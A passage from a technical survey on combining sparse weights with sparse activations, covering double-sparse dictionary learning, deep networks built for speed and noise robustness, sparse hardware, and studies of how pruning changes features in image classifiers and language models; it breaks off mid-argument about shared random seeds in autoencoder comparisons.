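A first experiment used 200,000 patches from a single photograph. The sparse dictionary matched the error of a dense one with 36 nonzero entries per atom for 12 × 12 patches (25% of the number of pixels), 40 for 20 × 20 (10%) and roughly 20 for 32 × 32 (about 2%). Larger atoms therefore didn't need many more nonzero entries. This may be partly due to a shortage of data, since 200,000 patches are perhaps too few to train a dense dictionary for 1,024 pixels.

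The largest training set had 10 million patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Each atom combined 250 wavelets, and each patch used 60 atoms. Two passes through the data took about 2 days, versus 4.6 days for a dense dictionary of the same size. The sparse dictionary also reconstructed test patches slightly more accurately. Since data were plentiful, Sulam and colleagues conjecture that the sparsity constraint on the atoms also helps training avoid poor local minima.

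They also applied the method to whole images, using about 11,000 aligned 64 × 64 pixel face photographs. With the same number of coefficients per image, the learned dictionary beat ordinary wavelets by about 8 decibels, which means its squared error was roughly a sixth of theirs. This shows the benefit of learning the atoms but not of making them sparse, because the comparison included no dense learned dictionary of the same kind. Some of the gain also came from the cropping.

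### Recovering the true atoms

As with the parts found by NMF, atoms that rebuild images well aren't necessarily the true ones. Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2017), in *Provably Accurate Double-Sparse Coding*, gave the first efficient algorithm for the double-sparsity model that provably recovers the true atoms, provided the data really come from such a model:

$$x=\Phi A^*z^*+\text{noise}.$$

In their setting $\Phi$ is known and orthonormal (its atoms are perpendicular and have length 1), $A^*$ is unknown, inputs have $n$ entries, and there are $m$ atoms, where $m$ is at least $n$ and at most a constant multiple of it. The remaining assumptions on the atoms are:

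- Each column of $A^*$ has length 1 and at most $p$ nonzero entries, none of them much smaller than $1/\sqrt p$.
- Any two columns are nearly perpendicular, with a dot product of at most $\mu/\sqrt n$ for a suitably small $\mu$.
- The largest factor by which $A^*$ can stretch a vector is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ at most, which stops the atoms from crowding into a few directions.

Each code has at most $t$ active atoms, chosen uniformly at random. The coefficients of the active atoms are pairwise independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and no heavy tails, and none is close to zero. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of at most order $1/\sqrt n$.

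The algorithm first picks two inputs at random. If they have exactly one active atom in common, another input that resembles both probably uses that atom too. At each position, the algorithm averages the squared entries of all the inputs, weighting each input by the product of its similarities to the two. The $p$ largest averages give the positions of the atom's nonzero entries. A singular value decomposition restricted to these positions then gives a rough estimate of the entries' values, and a check on the singular values discards pairs that didn't share exactly one atom. Once it has estimated all the atoms, the algorithm refines them with gradient steps that keep the remaining entries at zero.

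Nguyen and colleagues prove that about $mp$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find the right positions with high probability. The refinement then reduces the error by a constant factor per step until the error is of order $\sqrt{t/n}$. The order of the atoms and their signs remain arbitrary.

They compare this with Arora and colleagues' (2015) algorithm for dense atoms, which needs about $mt$ samples. Sparse atoms therefore save samples when an atom has fewer nonzero entries than a code. For a given number of samples, the bound on running time also falls by a factor of $n$. With noise, the dense method needs an additional $\sigma^2mn^2/t$ samples, while the double-sparse method needs an additional $\sigma^2mnp/t$, which is smaller by a factor of $n/p$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

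In simulations with $n=64$, two nonzero entries per atom and six active atoms per input, the new algorithm was the fastest of four. It needed the fewest samples without noise, and slightly more than the Trainlets algorithm with noise.

The theorem doesn't cover the dictionaries described earlier. It requires $p$ to be at most a small constant times $\log n$. Sulam and colleagues used 250 nonzero entries per atom for patches of 1,024 pixels, and the natural logarithm of 1,024 is about 7. The proof also excludes bases with more atoms than pixels, which both they and Rubinstein and colleagues used. The assumption that atoms become active at random is doubtful for natural images, because some patterns regularly occur together.

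### Cheap atoms and readable atoms

All of this work aimed for speed, low storage and sample efficiency. Rubinstein and colleagues list low complexity, compactness, stability under noise and reduced overfitting as advantages of their model, and their experiments measure error and time. Sulam and colleagues print some of their atoms and recognise edges, textures and nearly flat regions among them, but they don't score the atoms or compare their readability with that of dense atoms.

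Nguyen and colleagues mention interpretability once, saying that the learned features can be interpretable if the base atoms are meaningful. Their proof shows why this condition is necessary. Because $\Phi$ is orthonormal, they can multiply the data by $\Phi^\top$ and treat the base as the identity. The guarantee is therefore the same whether the base atoms are pixels, cosines or a random rotation of either, which would be uninterpretable.

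Cosines are an intermediate case. Two frequencies describe each one exactly, but a sum of six is hard to picture. Rubinstein and colleagues show one learned atom that combines the cosines numbered (9,6), (8,5), (11,8), (7,8), (11,4) and (2,8), with coefficients of similar size. The indices and coefficients specify the atom completely, but one still has to add up the waves and look at the result to see what the atom looks like, just as with a dense atom.

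Conversely, a patch with a single bright pixel is very easy to describe, but it has a nonzero coefficient on all 64 cosines of the standard 8 × 8 basis. The number of cosines an atom needs is therefore a poor guide to how hard the atom is for a person to describe. The difficulty is greater for neural network activations, because there is no ready-made set of patterns with known meanings to use as $\Phi$.

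### From two sparse factors to many layers

Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, read the double-sparsity model differently. They call the base dictionary $D_1$, the sparse matrix $D_2$ and the code $z_2$. Since $D_2$ and $z_2$ are both sparse, one would expect their product $z_1=D_2z_2$ to be sparse too. Then $z_1$ is a sparse code for the input over $D_1$, and $z_2$ is a sparse code for $z_1$ over $D_2$. Nothing prevents a third layer, or more:

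$$x=D_1z_1,\qquad z_1=D_2z_2,\qquad z_2=D_3z_3,\ \dots$$

Papyan and colleagues call the columns of $D_1$ atoms and those of $D_1D_2$ molecules. In the worked example, the 100 cosines are the atoms, the 100 learned patterns are the molecules, and at most 24 of the 100 entries of $z_1$ are nonzero.

The product of a sparse matrix and a sparse code is sparse only if both have few enough nonzero entries. In the large Trainlets run, 60 active atoms with 250 wavelets each could use up to 15,000 wavelets, counting repeats, from a base of only about 3,000. If the positions were random, about 99% of the base would be active. The problem grows with depth. If every column has 6 nonzero entries and the deepest code has one, the codes below it can have up to 6, 36 and then 216 nonzero entries, so if the last of these layers has 100 units, all of them could be active.

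For this reason, Papyan and colleagues directly require every code to be sparse, whereas double sparsity requires this only of the deepest code. Their matrices are convolutional, meaning that each consists of small filters repeated at every position, and don't have to be sparse in general. They measure a code's sparsity by the number of nonzero entries in any one neighbourhood.

This model has a close connection to ordinary neural networks. A crude way to estimate $z_1$ is to take the dot product of the input with every atom, subtract a threshold $\beta$, and set negative results to zero. For one atom $d$ this gives

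$$\max(d^\top x-\beta,\,0)=\mathrm{ReLU}(d^\top x-\beta),$$

which is what a unit in a convolutional network computes, with $-\beta$ as its bias. Repeating the operation layer by layer gives the network's forward pass. A convolutional network with ReLUs therefore carries out a simple sparse-coding algorithm for this layered model, whether or not its designers had one in mind.

Papyan and colleagues derive conditions for recovering the codes when the dictionaries are known. Let $\mu(D_i)$ be the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms of layer $i$. If every neighbourhood of every code has fewer than $\tfrac12(1+1/\mu(D_i))$ nonzero entries, solving an L1 problem at each layer finds the codes exactly. With $\mu=0.1$, this allows 5 nonzero entries per neighbourhood. The plain forward pass is only guaranteed to come close to the true codes, under a condition that becomes stricter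 when some coefficients are much smaller than others.

With noise, the guarantees get weaker at deeper layers. Even for the L1 method, each layer multiplies the error bound by 7.5 times the square root of the number of nonzero entries in a patch of the code. With 4 such entries per patch in each of three layers, the bound is 3,375 times the original noise. This is a worst case, and actual errors may be far smaller.

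Papyan and colleagues justify adding sparse matrices to the layered model by noting that convolutional networks are often trained with an L1 penalty on the filters, though this penalty alone rarely makes weights exactly zero. Their experiments use synthetic signals built to satisfy the model, with one filter per layer, so they don't show whether the codes inside a trained network are sparse in the required sense. *Deep Double Sparsity Encoder* (2016) applied the two-factor model to deep learning more directly, by training a network to have both sparse features and sparse parameters.

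## Deep networks trained with both kinds of sparsity for speed and robustness

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers extended the idea of combining sparse weights with sparse activations from factorisations to deep networks. They wanted networks that were smaller, took less compute to train, ran faster or were less sensitive to noise, and they measured those properties. None of them measured interpretability, but their results are still relevant to it, partly because one experiment switched each kind of sparsity on and off separately.

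### A sparse-coding algorithm turned into a network

Zhangyang Wang and Thomas Huang built the network in *Deep Double Sparsity Encoder* from an algorithm for the L1 sparse-coding problem, which is to minimise $\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$ over the code $z$. The algorithm takes a step down the gradient of the first term, which changes $z$ to $z+D^\top(x-Dz)$, and then applies soft thresholding. If $D$ never lengthens a vector, repeating the two steps leads to the solution. Together they are

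$$z_{k+1}=\mathrm{soft}_\lambda\big(D^\top x+(I-D^\top D)\,z_k\big).$$

This step has the form of a network layer, since it multiplies the previous activations by a matrix, adds a term from the input, and applies a nonlinear function. Repeating it twice therefore makes a three-layer network, which gradient descent can train to classify images instead of reconstructing them. LISTA, an earlier network of this kind, has dense matrices.

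Wang and Huang substituted the double-sparsity model, $D=\Phi A$. As the base $\Phi$ they used the principal components of the training data, which are perpendicular directions of length 1. Then $\Phi^\top\Phi=I$, and the base drops out of the second term:

$$z_{k+1}=\mathrm{soft}_\lambda\big(A^\top\Phi^\top x+(I-A^\top A)\,z_k\big).$$

Each $A$ and $A^\top$ in the unrolled network becomes a separate matrix to train. Every 15 gradient steps, training keeps the $s$ largest entries by magnitude in each column of $A$ or row of $A^\top$ and sets the rest to zero. The soft thresholding, with a learned threshold, makes the activations sparse.

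With 784 pixels, 1,024 units per layer and $s=196$, the three-layer network has about 1.0 million weights, compared with 2.9 million for LISTA. But the units of one layer still connect densely to those of the next. Each entry of $A^\top A$ is the dot product of two columns with 196 nonzero entries out of 784. If the nonzero positions are random, two columns share about 49 of them, so $A^\top A$ is almost certainly dense.

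Wang and Huang tested their encoder on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared it with a dense network, the same network with random activations or random weights switched off during training, LISTA, and a version of the encoder without its shortcut connections. When they varied the layer width, the encoder's error rate was about 0.2 percentage points below LISTA's. The difference was larger with little training data. When trained on 5% of the images, the encoder lost about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, LISTA lost more than 6, and the version without shortcuts lost more than 4.

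The LISTA comparison comes close to testing what sparse weights add when activations are already sparse, although LISTA also used dropout (randomly silencing activations during training) and the encoder didn't. No comparison tests what sparse activations add when weights are already sparse. The version without shortcuts kept the thresholding, so its activations may have been sparse too. Wang and Huang say the encoder has "a clear interpretation", meaning that its layers correspond to steps of a known algorithm. They didn't examine what the units represent, and principal components of images are a poor base for doing so, because each one usually mixes nearly all the pixels.

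### Why two random sparse vectors rarely match

Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) of Numenta, a company that takes ideas from neuroscience, argued in *How Can We Be So Dense?* that sparsity makes a network robust to noise. In the simplest case, all the nonzero weights and inputs are 1, so a unit's dot product equals the overlap, the number of positions where both are nonzero. Suppose the unit responds when the overlap is at least $\theta$. Lowering $\theta$ lets it recognise more heavily corrupted versions of its pattern, but also makes it more likely to respond to unrelated inputs.

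For a unit with $w$ nonzero weights and a random input with $a$ of its $n$ positions active, the chance of a false match is a hypergeometric tail:

$$P(\text{overlap}\ge\theta)=\sum_{b\ge\theta}\binom{w}{b}\binom{n-w}{a-b}\Big/\binom{n}{a}.$$

Each term counts the ways to choose $b$ active positions among the unit's weights and the other $a-b$ elsewhere. Take $n=100$, $w=a=10$ and $\theta=5$, so that the unit still responds if noise moves half of the active positions in its pattern. The sum is

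$$\frac{252\times43{,}949{,}268+210\times2{,}555{,}190+\dots}{17{,}310{,}309{,}456{,}440}\approx0.00067,$$

or about 1 in 1,500. With 1,000 positions and the other numbers unchanged, it falls to about 1 in 130 million. If half the positions are active, by contrast, the chance is 63% for $n=100$ and still 62% for $n=1{,}000$. Extra dimensions help only if the vectors are sparse.

The formula is symmetric in $w$ and $a$. If half of a unit's weights are nonzero, or half of its input positions are active, sparsity in the other doesn't protect it. This is a reason to use both kinds of sparsity that doesn't depend on speed.

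This analysis assumes that every set of active positions is equally likely, which isn't true of a trained network. Ahmad and Scheinkman point out that if a layer mostly produces the same ten patterns, the rate of false matches will stay around 10%. They also simulated vectors with real-valued entries, and false matches again became exponentially rarer as the dimension grew. This held as long as the inputs weren't much larger in scale than the weights, since a very large entry can cause a match by itself.

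### Fixed connections, k winners and noisy digits

Their networks choose each hidden unit's connections at random before training and never change them. A "k-winners" step, which is TopK, replaces the ReLU. To stop a few units from winning all the time, the network multiplies each unit's value by

$$e^{\beta(\hat a-d)}$$

before ranking, where $d$ is how often the unit has recently won and $\hat a$ is the target rate. With a target of 10% and $\beta=1.5$, a unit that never wins gets a factor of 1.16, and one that wins half the time gets 0.55. The winners then pass on their original values.

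This "boosting" pushes the network towards the even spread of patterns that the calculation assumes. It could make the network harder to interpret, since features of real inputs are not equally common. A unit that has to be active on a tenth of all inputs can't stand for a feature that occurs in one input in a thousand.

Ahmad and Scheinkman tested networks on MNIST images at 11 noise levels, from no noise to half of each image's pixels turned nearly white. Over all 11 levels, a dense network with two convolutional layers classified 88% of the images correctly, and a sparse one 94%. On clean images, the dense network was slightly more accurate, at 99.3% versus 99.1%.

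They also made versions with some dense parts. Four of the networks differ only in the last hidden layer, including its size (1,000 units in the top row of this table, 700 in the bottom row). Their convolutional layers all have dense weights and sparse activations. Each entry is the share of images classified correctly across all noise levels.

| Last hidden layer | All weights nonzero | 30% of weights nonzero |
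|---|---|---|
| No limit on active units | 93.0% | 64.2% |
| 14% of units active | 91.2% | 94.3% |

Sparse weights helped by 3 points when the activations were sparse and hurt by 29 points when they weren't. Combining the two did best, but it beat using neither in this layer by only 1.3 points, and results varied by 1 to 3 points between random seeds. Most of the advantage over the fully dense network seems to come from the sparse activations in the convolutional layers. The overlap calculation doesn't explain the drop to 64% either, because the hidden units in that network also combined sparse weights with sparse inputs. Ahmad and Scheinkman report the drop without explaining it.

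A second test added white noise to recordings from Google Speech Commands, a dataset of single words spoken in one-second clips. The sparse network gave 29% more correct answers over all noise levels than the best dense one, with about the same accuracy on clean recordings. A sparser network, with 10% of the hidden layer's weights nonzero and 6.7% of its units active, kept most of this gain. Both tests used random noise, so they don't show whether the networks would resist noise designed to fool them.

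### Savings on paper and on hardware

In theory, the savings from sparse weights and sparse activations multiply. Ahmad and Scheinkman calculated that computing the input to the speech network's hidden layer took about 20 times fewer multiplications than in the dense version. But the network ran no faster, because the software they tried, PyTorch and TensorFlow, had too little support for sparse matrices.

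Two years later, Hunter and colleagues, also at Numenta, explained why this is hard to fix. Processors are fast at multiplying regular blocks of numbers stored next to each other in memory. A sparse matrix comes with an index of its nonzero entries, and the processor has to look up each position before it can fetch the matching input, which could be anywhere in memory. With sparse activations, the processor also has to find the winners for every new input. On a modern processor, multiplying a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with 96% zeros by a dense one of the same size was only about twice as fast as multiplying two dense matrices, although it needs 25 times fewer operations. Multiplying two such sparse matrices needs 625 times fewer operations but brought no speedup.

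Their solution, Complementary Sparsity, arranges the weight zeros to suit the hardware. Five filters that are each 80% zeros fit in the space of one dense filter if no two have a nonzero weight in the same position. Each weight carries a tag that identifies its filter. For each active input, the chip reads the matching weights, multiplies them by the input, and uses the tags to add each product to the right filter's sum. Because the packed weights are dense, only the activations need an index.

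Hunter and colleagues tested this on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, using a speech network with 5% of its weights nonzero and 10–12% of its units active. Its accuracy was similar to the dense network's. The table shows words processed per second.

| Network | One copy on the chip | Chip filled with copies |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3,049 | 12,195 (4 copies) |
| Sparse weights only | 35,714 | 689,655 (24 copies) |
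| Sparse weights and activations | 102,564 | 1,369,863 (20 copies) |

The filled chip was 112 times faster with both sparsities than with neither. Part of this speedup may come from the tools, since Hunter and colleagues built the dense version with the manufacturer's standard software and the sparse ones as custom designs. The bottom two rows are a fairer comparison. Sparse activations should have reduced the multiplications by another factor of 8 to 10, but they made one copy only 2.9 times faster and the filled chip only 2.0 times faster. The circuits that route the products take up space, and the first layer can't benefit because its input is dense.

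Each hidden unit in this network has 1,600 possible inputs. Given the total number of nonzero weights, each unit has at most about 85 connections on average, of which about 10 are active on a given input. A person could read through that many connections. But the experiments measured accuracy, throughput, power and chip resources, so it is unknown whether the units were any more meaningful than those of a dense network.

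A saving in operations is also worth less if the two sparsities together reduce accuracy more than each does separately. Mukherji, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Weight Sparsity Complements Activity Sparsity in Neuromorphic Language Models*, tested this by pruning two small recurrent language models. One was a conventional LSTM with dense activations. In the other, a unit passed on its value only when that value exceeded a learned threshold. They concluded that the two sparsities are largely independent.

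Figures that Mukherji and colleagues published in 2023 suggest that the two kinds of sparsity interfere somewhat. Pruning 90% of the weights raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 1.2 in the LSTM and by 3.6 in the activity-sparse model. At 95%, the increases were 9.4 and 8.6. For the same number of operations, however, combining the two was clearly better. At about 1 million operations per step, the activity-sparse model had a perplexity of 60.2 and the LSTM 66.5.

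### Sparsity used only during training

Raihan and Aamodt (2020), in *Sparse Weight Activation Training*, set out to make training cheaper. Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $y$, they are

$$y=Wa,\qquad g_a=W^\top g,\qquad g_W=g\,a^\top .$$

Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications. The first is the forward pass, the second sends the gradient back to the previous layer, and the third gives the gradient for the weights. Raihan and Aamodt tried dropping the smallest entries of each matrix in turn. In the forward pass, image classifiers tolerated missing weights better than missing activations. In the backward pass, they tolerated both, but dropping entries of $g$, the gradient with respect to the layer's output, did serious harm.

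Their method, SWAT, therefore uses only the largest weights in the first two multiplications and only the largest activations in the third, and leaves $g$ intact. $g_W$ is dense and updates every weight, including those left out of the forward pass, so a dropped weight can grow large enough to be used again. Accuracy fell when Raihan and Aamodt blocked updates to the dropped weights.

Because each multiplication has one sparse matrix and one dense one, the savings from sparse weights and sparse activations don't multiply. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs, 80% sparsity cut training operations by 76% and lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 75.2%. At 90% sparsity, operations fell by 86% and accuracy dropped to 72.1%. A variant that spread the sparsity unevenly across the layers cut operations by 60% and lost only 0.8 points of accuracy.

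The reported speed-up, 3.3 times at 80% sparsity, comes from a simulated chip. The simulator covered only the forward pass, so Raihan and Aamodt estimated the backward pass by rewriting it as a forward one. The trained network has sparse weights, but when it runs, its activations are as dense as an ordinary network's. The activation sparsity only reduced the computation needed for gradients during training, so it doesn't help anyone interpret the trained network.

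### Language models

*DuoGPT* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to language models. The method starts from a trained model, removes half of each layer's weights, and adjusts the rest so that the layer's output on sparse activations stays close to its original output on dense ones. When the model runs, it also drops the smaller half of the activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, the chip then loads only about a quarter of the weights into fast memory, as the product rule predicts. The model ran only 1.39 times faster because Yin and colleagues had no GPU program that exploits both kinds of sparsity at once. Average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69.0% to 60.5%.

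They also compared a model missing 30% of its weights and 30% of its activations with one missing only 50% of its activations. Both models load about half the weights. The two scored almost the same on school mathematics problems, 36.8% and 36.5%, so adding weight sparsity saved storage but made little difference to accuracy. In *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025), pruning activations reduced accuracy less than pruning weights to the same level in all four language models tested. Raihan and Aamodt found the opposite for the forward pass of image classifiers, though they applied the sparsity during training.

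Even extreme activation sparsity brings only modest gains on ordinary GPUs. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used an L1 penalty to silence over 99% of the hidden units in the feed-forward layers, with little effect on performance. With specially written GPU programs, the models ran up to 20.5% faster. Each of these layers has three matrices, and the model must still multiply by one of them in full because that multiplication determines which units are active. According to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), the common method of switching to ReLU mainly helps with only one of the three matrices, which accounts for about two-ninths of all operations in the models it studied.

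Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain, suit this kind of network better. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 handles irregular sparse weights efficiently and transmits only nonzero activations (*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity*, 2025). But the benefit still depends on how the chip stores the weights. In measurements from *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators* (2025), equal increases in weight and activation sparsity helped about equally in a network whose weights Loihi 2 stores in sparse form. In convolutional networks, whose weights it stores in dense form by default, raising weight sparsity from 0% to 90% saved less energy than raising activation sparsity from 20% to 40%.

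*To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used both kinds of sparsity to pretrain language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. NVIDIA's GPUs can speed up a matrix multiplication if at most two of every four neighbouring entries in one of the matrices are nonzero. The weights follow this pattern, and the activations follow a related one that allows many more zeros. As in SWAT, each multiplication has exactly one sparse matrix, here because the hardware can't take advantage of sparsity in both.

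The smaller model trained with sparse steps for the first half and dense steps for the second. Its final loss was 2.755, compared with 2.758 for a fully dense model. When two-thirds of the steps were sparse, its average benchmark score fell from 0.527 to 0.518. The larger model needed dense training for 38,000 of its 48,000 steps. Madhyastha and colleagues estimated speed-ups of 1.35 and 1.39 times from timings of single multiplications.

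Since training ends with dense steps, the finished models don't have sparse weights. Even during the sparse steps, a hidden unit in the larger model kept about 2,048 of its 4,096 incoming weights, far too many for a person to trace. Weight-sparse transformers built for interpretability need many more zeros, in irregular positions that GPUs can't exploit well, which is one reason they take so much compute to train.

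## What pruning a network does to its features

The usual way to get a weight-sparse network is to train a dense one and then prune it. The experiments on speed did not test whether pruning changes what the units respond to. A smaller number of studies did, first in image classifiers and later in language models, where researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare the features before and after pruning.

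### Pruned image classifiers

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, applied it to ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They removed 20% of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, retrained, and repeated. Every pruned network had as many units as the original, so it could in principle have as many interpretable units.

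They saw three possible outcomes. Pruning might remove connections that obscure a simpler function, it might force the network into a more compressed and less readable representation, or it might do neither. They tested this with network dissection, which compares a unit's activations with images whose pixels people have labelled by colour, texture, object and scene. For each unit, the method marks the places where its activation is in the top 0.5% and computes their overlap with each labelled concept, as intersection divided by union. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap exceeds 0.05. This threshold is low enough that a unit marking 100 pixels passes if it shares only 10 of them with a dog that also covers 100, since the overlap is then 10/190, or about 0.053.

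The number of interpretable units among the 2,048 in the last group of layers stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained. With further pruning, both that number and accuracy fell. All three trained networks showed this pattern, and pruning did not increase the number of interpretable units in any of them. After 89% of the weights were removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept.

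Removing weights can nevertheless produce interpretable units in an untrained network. In *Concept-Monitor* (2023), some neurons matched simple concepts such as colours after pruning, even though the remaining weights had been reset to their random starting values. The choice of which weights to keep therefore encodes some of what the network learned.

In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) found that light pruning helped and heavy pruning did harm. They pruned ResNet-18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Removing 70% of the weights lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 84.0%. Pruning also concentrated the network's saliency maps, which show how much each pixel affects the output, on fewer pixels. Most of that gain came from removing the first 10% or 20% of the weights. They then deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured how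 quickly accuracy fell. Maps made from plain gradients did best with about 20% of the weights pruned, while those made with integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, did best at 50–70%.

To see what the hidden units represent, which saliency maps don't show, Suwal and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the network's activations on image crops and looked at the resulting concepts for one class, "parachute". In the dense network, the top concepts were coloured canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onwards, they increasingly mixed in water, unrelated textures and folds of fabric, and by 70% most were mixed or irrelevant. Frankle and Bau had found no such loss while accuracy held up, but they counted single units that matched any of many concepts, whereas Suwal and colleagues inspected one class by eye.

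### Sparse final layers

The best evidence that sparse weights help people comes from networks in which only the last layer is sparse. This layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of learned features, 2,048 of them in ResNet-50. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the features fixed and refitted the weights with an elastic net, which combines an L1 penalty with a squared L2 penalty. With about 20 to 30 features per class, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

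They then tested whether people could predict the network's output. Each participant saw pictures representing five features that the layer used for some class, along with the features' weights, but not the name of the class. The participant then had to pick which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. People were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer, which is barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

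The features were the same in both cases, so the improvement can't have come from clearer features. Five features make up a much larger part of a decision that uses 20 than of one that uses 2,048. A related measurement supports this explanation. The sparse ImageNet layer reached 69.8% accuracy with only its ten largest weights per class and 10.8% without them. The dense layer reached 58.5% with only its top ten and 55.2% without them, so a person who inspects only the largest weights of a dense layer misses much of what it does.

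The sparse layer also helped find faults. Wong and colleagues examined a comment classifier that other researchers had trained not to treat mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. The features in its sparse layer showed that the classifier instead treated these mentions as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments flipped the sparse version's prediction 74.4% of the time. The same edits flipped the original dense classifier's prediction 62.2% of the time, so the fault wasn't an artefact of the sparse layer.

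### Matching features in dense and pruned language models

Language models have no equivalent of pixel labels, but one can train one sparse autoencoder before pruning and another after, then compare their atoms. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) did this for Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, removing up to 60% of the weights without retraining.

They compared magnitude pruning with Wanda, which also takes the inputs into account. Wanda runs a small sample of text through the model and gives each weight the score

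$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over the sample. Within each row of $W$, it removes the weights with the lowest scores. A small weight on a large input can therefore survive while a larger weight on a nearly silent input goes.

The autoencoders were TopK models with 64 active latents and eight latents for each dimension of the model's activations. Borobia and colleagues counted a feature as surviving if its atom and an atom from the pruned model's autoencoder were each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning. With 30% of Gemma 2's weights removed, 79% of features survived under Wanda and 21% under magnitude pruning. With 50% of Llama's weights removed, the figures were 71% and 51%.

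They also sorted the dense model's latents into fifths by how often each latent was active. The table shows survival for the rarest and most frequent fifths, and each model's perplexity on WikiText-2 before and after pruning.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude 30% | 64 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda 30% | 64 → 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
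| Gemma 3, Wanda 50% | 64 → 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2, Wanda 30% | 410 → 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama, Wanda 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama, Wanda 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama, magnitude 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |

Rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones in every row. In 11 of 17 conditions, the survival rate fell with each successive fifth of features, from the rarest to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features are more vulnerable because they depend on weights that many other features share, while rare ones rely on more specific combinations of weights. On this view, pruning keeps specialised features and destroys generic ones.

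The 100 latents that matched best had almost the same effect on the model's output as the 100 that matched worst, although one would expect the surviving features to matter more. The researchers silenced each latent in turn and measured how far the model's predicted distribution over next tokens moved. In the dense Gemma 3, for example, the average shifts for the two groups (measured by KL divergence) were 0.695 and 0.696, and no condition showed a difference above 1.2%.

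This is weaker evidence than it looks. As Borobia and colleagues describe the procedure, they encoded the activations, silenced one latent, decoded the result and compared the output with the original model's. The shift therefore includes the effect of replacing the activations with an imperfect reconstruction, which is the same whichever latent they silenced. Their autoencoder for Gemma 3 left 37% of the variance unexplained, and an average latent was active on only 0.7% of tokens, so the reconstruction error could easily account for nearly all of the 0.695 and hide any difference between the groups. Subtracting the shift caused by the reconstruction alone would have given a better test.

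### Broken models

Several of the pruned models hardly worked. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly among them would give a perplexity of about 262,000. The model with half its weights removed by Wanda had a perplexity of 34,020, which means it retained little ability to predict text. Magnitude pruning at the same level pushed perplexity above a million. Features that disappear from such a model are weak evidence about models that anyone would use.

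The Llama model with 30% of its weights removed by Wanda is much more relevant, because its perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9. In that model, the rarest features survived 1.7 times as often as the most frequent ones, compared with 5.2 times in the Gemma 3 result at the top of the table. Rare features therefore survive more often even when pruning leaves the model working, though the largest ratios come from models that pruning broke.

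Feature survival also does not track how well a model works. In Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved 67% of the features and magnitude pruning 52%, but the Wanda model had higher (worse) perplexity. Borobia and colleagues say that Wanda consistently did better on perplexity, but in their own figures for Gemma 3 it did worse at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the model works, either. Google's published autoencoder for the dense Gemma 3 left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained on the model with a perplexity of 34,020, compared with 1.1% on the dense one. A few very large activations may explain this. If they account for most of the variance, an autoencoder that reproduces them scores well even if it gets everything else wrong. This would fit with the fact that activations in a deeper layer of Gemma 3 were too large for the 16-bit number format. It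 would also fit with the results of the autoencoders that Borobia and colleagues trained, which first rescaled every coordinate to the same variance and did much worse on the dense model.

On those rescaled activations, the unexplained share fell from 37% in the dense Gemma 3 to 24% after Wanda had removed 60% of the weights. Pruning had made the activations easier to compress, but perplexity was now above 110,000, so there was little left in the model worth interpreting.

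### The shared random seed

A more serious problem is how the matches arose. Borobia and colleagues trained several autoencoders on each model, each starting from different random weights. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between two autoencoders trained on the same model, but 50% to 80% matched between one trained on a dense model and one trained on a lightly pruned version. Borobia and colleagues treat the low figure as a noise floor and conclude that the matches reflect real effects of pruning.

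But pruning shouldn't make two dictionaries more alike than if both were trained on the same unpruned model. The obvious difference is the seed. The comparisons between dense and pruned models used seed 0 for both autoencoders, so they started from the same random atoms. An atom that barely moved during training would match its counterpart regardless of how similar the two models were.

The atoms needn't stay very close to their starting point for this to happen. Suppose two atoms each end with cosine similarity $c$ to their shared starting direction $u$, and otherwise move in unrelated directions:

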